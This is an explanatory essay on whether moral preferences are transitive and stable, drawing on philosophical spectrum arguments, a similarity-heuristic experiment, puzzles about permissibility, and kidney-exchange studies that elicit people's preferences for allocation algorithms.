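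A person who tosses a coin for every answer satisfies both the weak utility model and the random utility model, even though both are restrictive. Her choice probabilities are all 50%. They satisfy the weak utility model because none is below half, and the random utility model because a mixture in which every ranking is equally likely also gives 50% on every pair. With enough repetitions, Bayesian model selection would favor the random utility model. Every combination of probabilities close enough to 50% satisfies that model, but many of them violate the weak utility model because slight preferences on a few pairs can form a cycle.

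So "varying but transitive preferences" can describe both someone who occasionally reconsiders a firm ranking and someone with no moral view at all. Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues write that their results suggest "some order underlying the apparent chaos". The best evidence for this order is that their participants agreed about physical care and loyalty, which would not have happened if they had chosen by tossing coins. The fit of the random utility model is much weaker evidence.

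Choice proportions can also hide cycles. Suppose that on half the occasions a judge says that cruelty is worse than cheating, cheating worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than cruelty, and that on the other half she reverses all three answers. Her answers never form a transitive ranking, but she chooses each option in every pair 50% of the time, so she fits both models as well as the coin-tosser does.

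To identify her, a researcher has to look at which answers she gives together. Birnbaum (2021) did this with gambles, giving participants each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. A different answer to the same question within a session is probably an error, while a pattern of answers that changes between sessions suggests a change of mind. Most participants' data were consistent with transitivity, but 7 of the 22 showed significant evidence of intransitive patterns at least part of the time.

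Researchers still disagree about how common intransitive preferences are outside morality. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that violations were no more frequent than expected from a test with a 5% error rate. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), later experiments failed to replicate the behavior Tversky had reported. But in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor review six replications of his lottery task and find that many individuals predictably violated his majority criterion. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because someone like the adviser violates the majority criterion but satisfies the random utility model.

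This does not resolve all of the disagreement. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) also reports violations but calls them rare. As its title indicates, preferences are more likely to be transitive when people assess each option as a whole. Tversky's gambles invite people to compare the chances and then the prizes, so a small difference in either is easy to ignore. Comparing a wrong involving a squirrel with one involving a bake sale in this way is harder, so people whose judgments about seven different kinds of wrongdoing are transitive might still produce cycles when harms differ in small steps.

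The number of participants matters less than it would in a survey, because each person's repeated answers are a separate test. Even so, if none of 28 randomly chosen people violates a model, up to about 10% of the population could still do so (the upper 95% limit), and more if the test misses some violators. The study is good evidence against the idea that most people's moral judgements are hopelessly cyclical, but it can't show that nobody's are.

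Some of the variation may also come from the stories. Wasson and colleagues cite the 2025 study as an example of research that pools answers across items, conditions or blocks. Suppose a judge is certain that running over a squirrel is worse than cheating at cards, and equally certain that cheating in an exam is worse than hitting a sleepy pupil's hand with a ruler. If a researcher pools these answers, the judge will seem to waver over whether violations of physical care or of fairness are worse, although she was certain about each pair of acts. Pooling also favors the random utility model, because the average of several sets of probabilities that satisfy the model always satisfies it, and the average can satisfy it when the separate sets do not.

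### No single ordering to hand over

Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues advise policymakers to work on reconciling differences between people, along with each person's own uncertainty. This is hard for anyone who wants to build a person's moral ranking into a rule, such as one for allocating scarce treatment. If the weak utility model is right about her, they can use the ranking she follows most of the time and treat her other answers as mistakes. If the random utility model is right, those answers were not mistakes, because they came from rankings she held at the time.

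The designer could use the answer the judge gives most often for each pair, but these answers may form a cycle, as the adviser's did. Scoring each wrong by how often she judges it worse than the others can produce ties. For the judge with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, cruelty, cheating and disloyalty all score 50%.

The designer may not be able to use the ranking she holds most often, because the proportions may not reveal which one that is. If she compares cruelty, cheating and disloyalty and chooses each option half the time in every pair, she might rank them in that order half the time and in the reverse order the other half, or she might hold all six possible rankings equally often. In the first case she never thinks cheating is the worst of the three, and in the second she thinks so a third of the time. A designer who looked only at the proportions could not distinguish these cases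 by repeating the same pairs.

Finding out what makes her ranking change would be more useful. The adviser's three rankings all came from one stable criterion, and a rule based on walking distance would have predicted every choice she made. The designer can put the details of a case, such as who gets hurt and how badly, into the rule if a person's moral rankings change with them, but if the rankings change with the person's mood, someone has to decide which mood should count.

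## A few great harms against many small ones

Checking someone's judgements for cycles is only useful if a cycle shows a mistake. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin deny that it always does. They argue that "better than", all things considered, is not transitive. If they are right, a person could judge that x is better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, and be correct all three times.

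### The spectrum argument

Rachels (1998) developed the argument with pains and pleasures of very different intensities. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* sets out the three claims about pain that the argument relies on. First, any pain, however intense and long, is better than one that is slightly less intense but lasts much longer. Second, small reductions in intensity lead all the way from extreme pain to very mild discomfort. Third, very mild discomfort for any length of time is better than extreme pain for a significant time. Each step to a slightly milder but much longer pain therefore makes things worse, yet the mild discomfort at the end is better than the extreme pain at the start.

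The same puzzle arises when the number of people suffering grows, instead of the length of one person's suffering. In Norcross's *Great Harms from small benefits grow* (1998), a passer-by can cure Agnes, a young woman, of a fatal fever, but a billion people will be spared headaches only if she dies. Small steps can connect extremes like these in a case where a rescuer can carry out only one of 22 rescues. Each rescue after the first spares three times as many people a year of pain as the one before, but the pain is 20% less intense.

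| Rescue | People saved | Pain each would have suffered (worst = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 80 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 |
| 6 | 243 | 33 |
| 11 | 59,049 | 11 |
| 16 | 14 million | 3.5 |
| 22 | 10.5 billion | 0.9 |

It seems better to save three people from a pain of 80 than one from a pain of 100, and better still to save nine from a pain of 64. Each further step seems better too, because three times as many people escape a pain that is nearly as bad. If "better than" is transitive, it must be better to save ten billion people from a year of mild discomfort than one person from a year of the worst pain there is. Many people think it is worse, so their judgement about the first and last rescues forms a cycle with their 21 judgements about neighboring ones.

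Someone who ranks the rescues by total pain prevented avoids the cycle, because each step multiplies that total by 2.4. Rescue 22 therefore prevents about 96 million times as much pain as rescue 1. Norcross takes this approach and argues that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the claims about pain do not strictly imply a cycle, and compared the argument to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. If each reduction in pain is smaller than the last, the pain could keep falling forever without becoming mild. The rescues avoid this problem because each cuts the pain by the same fraction and the series ends after 21 cuts.

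Rachels explains the cycle by saying that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind, so the number of people helped can determine which of two neighboring rescues is better without determining which of two distant ones is. Temkin, whose book *Rethinking the Good* (2012) develops the argument at length, thinks that value may be "essentially comparative", meaning that which considerations are relevant to an outcome depends on what it is compared with. On the opposing view, called the internal aspects view, an outcome's value depends only on its own features. Ingmar Persson has tried to combine a view of this kind with failures of transitivity, but Temkin objects in *Reply to Persson* (2014) that the combination loses much of what attracts people to the internal aspects view.

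Handfield thinks comparative value gives very limited support for cycles (*Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*). Value could depend on comparisons and still be transitive. Conversely, Muñoz (2022) argues in *Sources of transitivity* that transitivity can fail even if values never change with context, provided they have several dimensions and do not simply add up.

To illustrate this with the rescues, suppose a judge gives the larger rescue one point for every tripling of the number of people saved, and gives the smaller rescue the square of the difference in pain, divided by 450. When she compares rescues 1 and 2, the larger gets 1 point and the smaller gets 20²/450, or about 0.9, so she prefers the larger. She also prefers the larger rescue at every later step, because the differences in pain get smaller. But when she compares rescues 1 and 22, the larger gets 21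 points and the smaller gets 99.1²/450, or about 21.8, so she prefers the smaller. Her preferences form a cycle, even though she applied the same rule to the same numbers throughout. The rule need not be morally good to show that a cycle can arise without wavering or carelessness.

### Arguments for transitivity

John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". "Better" is the comparative of "good" as "taller" is of "tall", and it makes no sense to say that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob taller than Cleo, and Cleo taller than Ann. On this view, anyone who ranks options in such a cycle has made at least one false judgement, and no example could show that "better than" is not transitive.

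Broome's argument assumes that when we judge one outcome better than another, we are comparing how much goodness each has, which Temkin denies. Temkin could also accept Broome's account of "better" and restate the puzzle in terms of which rescue is more worth choosing. Even if Broome is right about the word, we can't tell from its meaning which of the 22 judgements is false. Broome distrusts intuitions about very large numbers, which would cast doubt on the comparison between one person and ten billion.

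Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) relies on a principle of dominance, under which improving every part of a situation improves the whole, as long as the parts do not affect each other's value. Suppose again that x is better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. Three islands with no contact between them each have a different one of these outcomes. Now the island with y gets x, the island with z gets y, and the island with x gets z. Every island has improved, so the islands together should be better off. But there is still one island with each outcome, so the only thing that seems to have changed is which island has which.

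A defender of cycles can reply that how the parts compare does not determine how the wholes compare. This fits Temkin's view of value, but it means accepting that a change that improves every island, with no side effects, might not be an improvement overall. Huemer keeps transitivity and accepts its surprising consequences, including that a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller population with excellent lives.

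The money-pump argument is about action rather than meaning. Suppose an official prefers health program X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. She is running X, so she will pay a little to switch to Z, a little more to switch from Z to Y, and a little more to switch from Y to X. After three payments, she is back to running X.

However, she can avoid this if she knows that all three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the series. She can work out that if she trades Z for Y, she will then trade Y for X, which she likes less than Z. So she pays once to switch to Z, which is a good deal by her own standards, and refuses the next offer.

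Wlodek Rabinowicz and Johan Gustafsson have devised more elaborate series of offers that exploit people who plan ahead like this. These assume that she decides afresh at each stage, so she may still escape if she makes a plan at the start and sticks to it. Even an inescapable pump would show only that acting on cyclic preferences is costly. Showing that no cycle of betterness exists would take a further argument, because acting on true beliefs can also be costly.

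### Finding the faulty step

Someone who accepts transitivity but still thinks that rescue 1 is better than rescue 22 must reject at least one of the 21 steps, and none is an obvious one to reject. If they reject the step from rescue 9 to rescue 10, they must hold that a 20% difference in pain matters more there than tripling the number of people, although it matters less at the step before. Pummer discusses a related problem called hypersensitivity.

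Giving up transitivity does not remove the threshold, however. Suppose we compare every rescue directly with rescue 22. Rescue 1 is better than rescue 22 and rescue 21 is worse, so somewhere between them there must be two neighboring rescues, one that is better than rescue 22 and one that is not. Temkin therefore also has to explain how a small difference in pain can change a verdict.

The threshold may be vague. It may be impossible to say which step is wrong, just as nobody can say which grain turns a collection of sand into a heap. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that vagueness explains at least some spectrum arguments, even though they differ in form from the puzzle about heaps.

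Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that some steps in such sequences are only "almost better", a relation that allows cycles. They compare the result to Condorcet's paradox, the cycle that can arise in majority preferences. Suppose there are 21 reasonable ways to rank 22 rescues, and in each ranking all but one of the 21 steps are improvements. The exception is a different step in each ranking, and every rescue before it ranks above every rescue after it. Each step is therefore an improvement in 20 of the 21 rankings, but rescue 1 ranks above rescue 22 in all of them. A person who considers one step at a time will find strong support for each, although no reasonable ranking makes every step an improvement.

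### Which patients should the health service treat?

Voorhoeve also offers a psychological explanation for the cycle in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* (2008). He argues that people who compare pains use a similarity heuristic, which leads them to ignore small differences in intensity, as some people ignore small differences between Tversky's gambles. If neither option is better in every respect, they look for a respect in which the two are similar. If there is exactly one, they disregard it and choose the option that is better in the other respect. Otherwise, they decide in some other way.

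In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments* (2018), Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace tested whether people use this heuristic to make moral choices. They recruited 82 people at University College London, 72% of them students, and excluded three who repeatedly chose an option that was worse in every respect. Participants decided which of two groups of patients the National Health Service should treat. All the patients were in their mid-thirties, and treatment would return them to perfect health for the rest of a normal lifespan. Each participant judged each of 16 pairs of groups three times. Five of the groups formed a short spectrum, with well-being measured on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health).

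| Group | Well-being if untreated | Gain per patient | Patients | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 48 | 2.40 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.09 | 27 | 2.43 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.13 | 19 | 2.47 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.17 | 15 | 2.55 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.22 | 12 | 2.64 |

In any pair of these, the smaller group is worse off and treating it does more good in total. Utilitarians, egalitarians and people who give priority to the worst off should therefore all treat the smaller group. The next table shows the share of participants who chose the larger group at least two times out of three.

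| Larger group | Over B | Over C | Over D | Over E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 42% | 32% | 23% |
| B | | 54% | 24% | 30% |
| C | | | 52% | 24% |
| D | | | | 38% |

Most participants chose A over B and B over C, but most also chose C over A. The article reports three such cycles. (Its text says that the majority preferred B to D and its figures show the reverse, but there are three cycles either way.) The cycles do not affect the group's first choice, E, which a majority preferred to each of the other four options.

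People chose differently when the groups were far apart. Given a choice between 50 patients at 0.80 and 10 patients at 0.05, 86% treated the 10, although treating the 50 would have produced a larger total gain. Almost half of all participants made this choice and also chose A over B. Their decision to treat the 10 counts against the suggestion that they were utilitarians who had miscalculated, because a utilitarian would have treated the 50.

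Some individual participants had cycles too. Of the 79 participants, 28 had cycles of the kind the heuristic predicts, 4 had only other cycles and 47 had none. Voorhoeve and colleagues argue that careless errors would have produced both kinds of cycle equally often. That is true if errors are equally likely on every pair, but people presumably make more errors when two groups are close.

Suppose someone prefers to treat the worse off but chooses wrongly 40% of the time between A and B and between B and C, and 10% of the time between A and C. She will produce the predicted cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) 14.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9), but the opposite cycle only 3.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1). Finding more predicted cycles than opposite ones is therefore weaker evidence for the heuristic than it appears.

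Better evidence comes from participants' written explanations. In the choice between A and B, 41% cited the similarity of the health gains. One wrote that treating A helped 21 more people and that there was "only 0.04 difference in severity of problem". Voorhoeve and colleagues also matched each participant to the rule that best predicted their choices. That rule was the similarity heuristic for 42%, always treating the worse off for 35%, and always treating the larger group for 13%. The heuristic had some advantage because the researchers let the groups that counted as similar vary between participants. Without this flexibility, its share fell to 37%.

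Voorhoeve and colleagues conclude that judgements based on the heuristic are untrustworthy, including the intuitions that Rachels and Temkin rely on. They advise philosophers not to test theories of justice with cases that invite people to use the heuristic.

### How Temkin could answer

A defender of Temkin can accept everything the experiment found. Treating A instead of B helps 1.8 times as many people, but each gains only five-ninths as much, so the total benefit is the same and the choice is hard to justify. The steps in the spectrum argument are much more favorable, because each triples the number of people helped and reduces the benefit per person by only a fifth. Utilitarians accept every such step, and so does anyone who gives moderate extra weight to the worse off. The similarity heuristic would lead to the same choice, but people can reach a correct answer by a crude method, and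 there are good reasons for this one.

Rachels could also say that it is correct to use different considerations for close and distant harms. This is a less convincing defence of the participants who chose A over B. Even if the slightly larger gain per patient did not matter in that choice, they would have to explain why more patients should outweigh both a greater total gain and the needs of the worse off.

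The judgement that helping a few people a lot is better than helping many people a little is also open to doubt. Voorhoeve and colleagues cite a survey of senior Canadian health professionals, most of whom would rather give 500 cancer patients 20 more years of life each than give 10,000 patients one more year each, although both options add up to 10,000 years. The researchers suggest that the professionals thought about each patient separately, so that one extra year seemed similar to none. But they acknowledge that the professionals may instead have compared the size of the benefit with the number of patients. The options would then be dissimilar in both respects, and the heuristic would not favour either one. The experiment doesn't directly show how these professionals saw the choice, so it does little to discredit their answer.

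The experiment involved 79 people, mostly students at a selective university. The screen showed patient numbers in larger type than well-being scores, and it gave the start and end of each improvement but not its size. Both features could have made the health gains look more alike. Even so, the results give a good reason to distrust a close comparison that people justify only by saying that the harms are similar. A defender of Temkin needs to justify each step without ignoring the difference in pain.

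### Permission without a ranking

The relation "may be done instead of" is not transitive, whether or not "better than" is. In a case the philosopher Frances Kamm devised in 1985, someone can keep a promise to meet a friend for lunch, save a stranger's life at great personal sacrifice, or do nothing. She may do nothing rather than save the life, because the sacrifice is too much to demand, and she may save the life rather than keep the promise. But she may not do nothing rather than keep the promise.

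Kamm explains this by saying that no single scale governs all three comparisons. People may pursue their own goals instead of making heroic sacrifices, and they may break a minor promise for the sake of a much greater good. But they may not neglect a duty just to suit themselves. Archer (2016) points out in *Moral Obligation, Self-Interest and The Transitivity Problem* that such cases need not violate the transitivity of "better than". Saving the life can be better than keeping the promise, which is better than doing nothing.

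Joe Horton's all-or-nothing problem (2017) has a similar structure. Two children are in mortal danger. A bystander can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing his arms, or save both by sacrificing his arms. Doing nothing seems permissible, because losing both arms is a terrible sacrifice. But saving only one child seems wrong, because he could save the other with no further sacrifice. Horton thinks that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, people ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one. This would imply that the bystander ought to save nobody rather than one child, which is hard to believe.

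Horton's solution is that a bystander who is willing to lose his arms to save one child is required to save both, and that if he is not going to save both, he ought at least to save one. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, objects that this leaves no room for going beyond the call of duty by making a sacrifice to help others, since anyone who makes the sacrifice was willing to make it. Pummer instead rejects the principle that leads from the two plausible judgements to the implausible one. On Pummer's view, saving one child is wrong when the bystander could save both, but if he is not going to save both, he is permitted to save one.

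In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Muñoz rejects the assumption that a wrong act must be worse than a permissible one. He distinguishes moral reasons, which count in favor of an act, from prerogatives, which only make it permissible to do less than the best. The weights below are his illustration.

| Act | Reasons | Prerogatives |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 |
| Save one | 5 | 0 |
| Save both | 10 | 0 |

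An act is permissible if no alternative has reasons that outweigh the act's own reasons and prerogatives combined. Doing nothing is permissible because its combined weight is 11, and the reasons for saving both weigh 10. Saving one has a combined weight of 5, so it is permissible when the alternative is doing nothing but wrong when the alternative is saving both. Saving one is still better than doing nothing.

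In Kamm's case, a fixed prerogative to do nothing would also excuse breaking the promise. Muñoz avoids this by saying that the strength of a prerogative depends on the alternative. Doing nothing spares the agent a great sacrifice if the alternative is saving a life, but not if the alternative is going to lunch.

The verdicts on Horton's three pairs do not alone settle what the bystander may do when he has all three options. Muñoz would permit only doing nothing or saving both. But someone could agree with him about every pair and still think all three acts are permissible in the full case, because saving one child is better than doing nothing, which is allowed. To rule this out, Muñoz needs the principle that removing an option never makes a permissible act wrong. Saving one child is wrong when the only alternative is saving both, so by this principle it is also wrong when all three options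 are available.

He also needs the principle that an act permissible in each of several menus is still permissible when those menus are combined. With this principle, he can infer from the pairs that doing nothing and saving both are each permissible in the full case. A researcher who asks only about pairs has to assume both principles.

### What a transitivity test can validate

If Broome or Huemer is right, a cycle in someone's settled judgements of betterness proves that at least one of those judgements is false, but not which one. The absence of a cycle does not prove that the judgements are true. The participants who always treated the larger group had a consistent ranking, but every standard theory of justice would reject some of their choices.

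If Temkin is right, the test can show whether a ranking fits a person's judgements but not whether those judgements are mistaken. He could also accept that the 28 people who compared seven kinds of wrongdoing had transitive preferences, because those wrongs did not form a graded series. To test his claim, researchers would have to use a graded series and repeat every comparison.

That would be difficult. Suppose someone always puts rescue 1 above rescue 22 but changes her mind about which step is faulty. Each of her rankings must reject at least one of the 21 steps, so on average she can accept a step at most 20/21 of the time, or about 95%. Someone with a stable cycle could accept every step every time, but if she makes a mistake in 5% of her answers, her choice proportions will look much like the first person's.

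The usual consistency test is too strict for judgments of permissibility. If a researcher records "both permissible" as a tie, the answers to Kamm's and Horton's cases and to Thomson's three trolley options count as inconsistent, because two ties and one strict preference cannot form a ranking. On Muñoz's account, answers are incoherent only if they form a strict cycle, which leaves no permissible option. Just 2 of the 27 possible answer patterns for three options are strict cycles when ties are allowed, so someone who answered at random would pass this more appropriate test 93% of the time.

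## Two patients and one kidney

Someone with kidney failure may have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is incompatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. In the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, algorithms choose the swaps. Sometimes several sets of swaps would help the same number of people, and the choice among them determines which patients go without a kidney. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tested a way to base that choice on the public's moral judgements. They collected pairwise comparisons, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to them and used the resulting scores in an exchange algorithm, which they ran only in simulations.

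### From 28 pairs to a tie-breaker

They first asked 100 people online to name four attributes of patients that an allocation policy morally should consider and four that it should not. Age was the most common suggestion (80 for and 10 against), perhaps partly because the instructions gave it as an example. Habits that affect health came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9). They gave each of these three attributes two possible values, which produced eight imaginary patients. Another 289 people then chose who should get the kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs.

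| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 94.0% | 1 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
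| 70 | 5 a day | None | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Each score is exp(u), where u is the patient's Bradley–Terry utility. The probability that a respondent prefers one patient to another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of the two scores. The predicted probability that a respondent prefers the top patient to the second is therefore 1/1.236, or 81%. Freedman and colleagues warn that a score four times as high doesn't make saving that patient four times as important.

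Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with that many transplants and the highest total score. The scores only break ties because the survey had not asked anyone to choose between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another.

In 20 simulations of five years each, the algorithm matched about 62% of patients with a donor, whether or not it used the scores. It matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate when it ignored the scores, but matched the top kind nearly twice as often as the bottom kind when it used them. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those in which the patient has type O.

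Freedman and colleagues then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.993), and the results hardly changed. Only the order of the scores matters when choosing between two patients, but their size can matter when choosing between groups. For example, the original scores favor saving one patient of the top kind and one of the bottom kind (1.003 in total) over two of the second kind (0.472), while the evenly spaced scores favor the two of the second kind (1.998 to 1.993). Such cases evidently made little difference in the simulations.

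An algorithm that uses only the ranking is more one-sided than the respondents whose choices produced it. The scores imply that about 60% of respondents would prefer a 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission to a 70-year-old light drinker with the same condition. The algorithm always picks the younger of two such patients.

Freedman and colleagues advise against using their scores in a real exchange. They want patients, donors and surgeons to help set the priorities, and they note that age would need more than two values. A later paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), also uses survey data from the Duke group, but with an economic model in which people's preferences can differ.

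### Weights on features

Real patients differ in too many ways for a survey to cover every pair. Researchers therefore usually estimate a weight for each feature and add up the weights to get a patient's utility.

Suppose a respondent's weights are 0.1 for each year of life that a transplant would add and 0.3 for each dependent, so that one dependent counts as much as three years of life. Patient A would gain 15 more years than patient B but has two fewer dependents. The difference in utility is 0.1 × 15 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.9, so the model predicts that the respondent will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9)), or about 71%. A researcher estimates the weights by logistic regression, which finds the values that make the respondent's answers most probable, and can then predict her choice between patients she has never seen.

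Freedman and colleagues also fitted a model of this kind. They seem to have printed its scores in the wrong rows of their table, because the scores multiply as the model requires only when they are assigned to patients in order of ID number. In that order, being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer by 0.29, and the ranking is the same as before.

A drawback lowers a patient's score by a smaller proportion when the patient already has another drawback. In the table above, skin cancer alone lowers the top patient's score to 0.236, and heavy drinking alone lowers it to 0.103. If the two effects simply multiplied, a patient with both would score 0.236 × 0.103, or 0.024, but that patient scores 0.036. The other combinations show the same pattern.

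A model like this cannot test whether someone's judgements are transitive. It gives every patient a number, so its predictions are transitive whatever the person answered. If she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of numbers can match all three answers, so the regression finds the best fit and treats the mismatch as noise.

Most kidney surveys could not reveal a cycle anyway, because they generate new patients at random for each question, and a cycle can only appear if the respondent compares the same three patients in all three pairs. The survey of eight patients is an exception, since its 28 questions cover every pair. Someone answering at random would have only a 0.015% chance of producing a ranking without cycles, so checking each person's answers for cycles would have been very informative. Freedman and colleagues instead fitted one scale to everybody's answers.

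### The same pair, session after session

Asking each question only once also can't show whether people would give the same answer again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for a second. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session (twice per session in the second study), with the patients and features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognize. The researchers analyzed responses from participants who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

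They measured response stability as the share of occasions on which a person chose whichever patient they chose more often. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 has a stability of 80%, and the lowest possible figure is 50%. These are the results of the second study:

| Repeated pairs | Share choosing the more popular patient | Average stability | Seconds taken for a person's usual answer | Seconds taken for the other answer |
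|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | Over 99% | 99.0% to 99.6% | | |
| First controversial pair | 63.2% | 85.8% | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| Second controversial pair | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| Third controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% | 9.1 | 12.4 |

A stability of 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure counts whichever answer a person gives more often. Someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average. Given how much participants varied, two answers by the same person to the same controversial pair would differ about a fifth of the time, which is more often than the 86% suggests. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

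Still, most of the disagreement over the controversial pairs was between people. In the second pair, one patient would gain 10 years and had an elderly dependent, and the other would gain 20 years and had none. The answers split 53% to 47%. If every participant had chosen between the patients with those probabilities each time, the average stability would have been about 59%, but it was 86%. A scale fitted to everyone's answers would put these two patients almost level, even though most participants had a clear favorite. Thurstone himself recognized this weakness in his method.

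People took longer over the unstable answers, so haste does not seem to explain them. In the second study, participants also had to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the instability either, since one uncontroversial pair differed in all five features, as the controversial pairs did.

The best predictor of how stable a person's answers were was the distance between the two patients on that person's own fitted scale. Answers were more stable when the patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43 for the controversial pairs). The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, but the pattern makes the weights harder to estimate. To learn how many years of life a person thinks a dependent is worth, a researcher needs that person's answers to close pairs, and those are the least reliable.

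Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often two models made the same prediction across all possible pairs of patients. For comparison, they did the same for an imaginary person who always followed one fixed rule.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
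| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Imaginary person with a fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Even the imaginary person's models disagree more than a tenth of the time, because one session provides too few answers to determine a model precisely. Boerstler and colleagues take the further gap of 7 to 9 points as evidence that real people change how they decide between sessions. But the imaginary person never wavers, and a real person with fixed weights who wavers on close pairs would also produce a different fitted model each time. A fairer comparison would use an imaginary person who wavered as much as the participants did.

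Response stability also limits how well any model can predict. If someone chooses patient A 86% of the time, a model given only the facts about the two patients does best by always predicting A, and will still be wrong 14% of the time. The models of individual participants predicted 91% of answers in the first study and 89% in the second, but many of the pairs were easy. On the hard pairs, even a better algorithm could not exceed this limit without information about what had changed between one answer and the next.

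Moral judgements about kidneys don't seem unusually unstable. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas, rating on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. The participants judged the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later, with the characters' names changed. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% moved from one side of the scale to the other (10% for the footbridge dilemma). These figures compare two answers by the same person, so they are comparable to the one-fifth for controversial kidney pairs, not the 14%.

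Philosophers often test moral theories against their judgements about particular cases. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, two incompatible judgements about the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct. If people switch between them for no reason, neither judgement is good evidence for a theory.

### Wavering or a change of mind

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger kidney study, followed 404 people over three to five sessions. They departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. The researchers grouped people by how stable their answers were and by how much their fitted models changed. Models trained on each person's own answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The gap was 5 points with a version of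 the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together.

People who waver are harder to predict even if their values never change, so these gaps don't show that anyone changed their mind. The timing of the errors is better evidence that some people did. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group got worse as more questions passed since the model's training. Wavering alone would have made the predictions equally bad throughout.

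Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have got tired and stopped reading everything, in which case a designer should prefer their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the designer should prefer the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers cannot tell from choices alone which preferences an AI system should follow, because the choices don't show why a person's answers changed.

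### How people say they decide

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about the reasons for their choices. Each person talked through three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone and came from Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs.

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise weighted a feature unevenly. For some, it mattered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One said that the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. A model with a weight of 0.3 per dependent misrepresents this person's view, because it adds as much for the second child as for the first. Other participants cared about time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when they thought a patient on dialysis was in danger of dying.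 Some counted dependents only if they were young.

A richer utility function could represent all of these views. It could give one weight to having any dependents and another to having waited more than five years, and still assign each patient a single number.

It could not handle people who ignore small differences between patients. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the two patients' years were close. Suppose that "close" means within five years and that she compares these patients:

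| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 15 | 1 |
| Z | 20 | 0 |

She chooses X over Y and Y over Z because of the dependents, but Z over X because of the ten extra years. Tversky looked for the same kind of cycle in choices between gambles. If she judges each pair equally often, the best-fitting linear model makes one dependent worth exactly five years. It then gives her a 50% chance of choosing either patient in every pair, even though she follows a clear rule and always chooses the same patient from a given pair.

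Others used a points system, which is closer to a linear model. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighing up the features best matched their own approach. But they could generally say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant. Six expressed uncertainty about their choices, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their answers. People's explanations may not match how they decide, and three pairs are too few to check whether they do. But the interviews show differences that a survey recording only choices would miss, such as whether an answer was confident or reluctant. One participant made a choice and then said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

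### When neither answer is right

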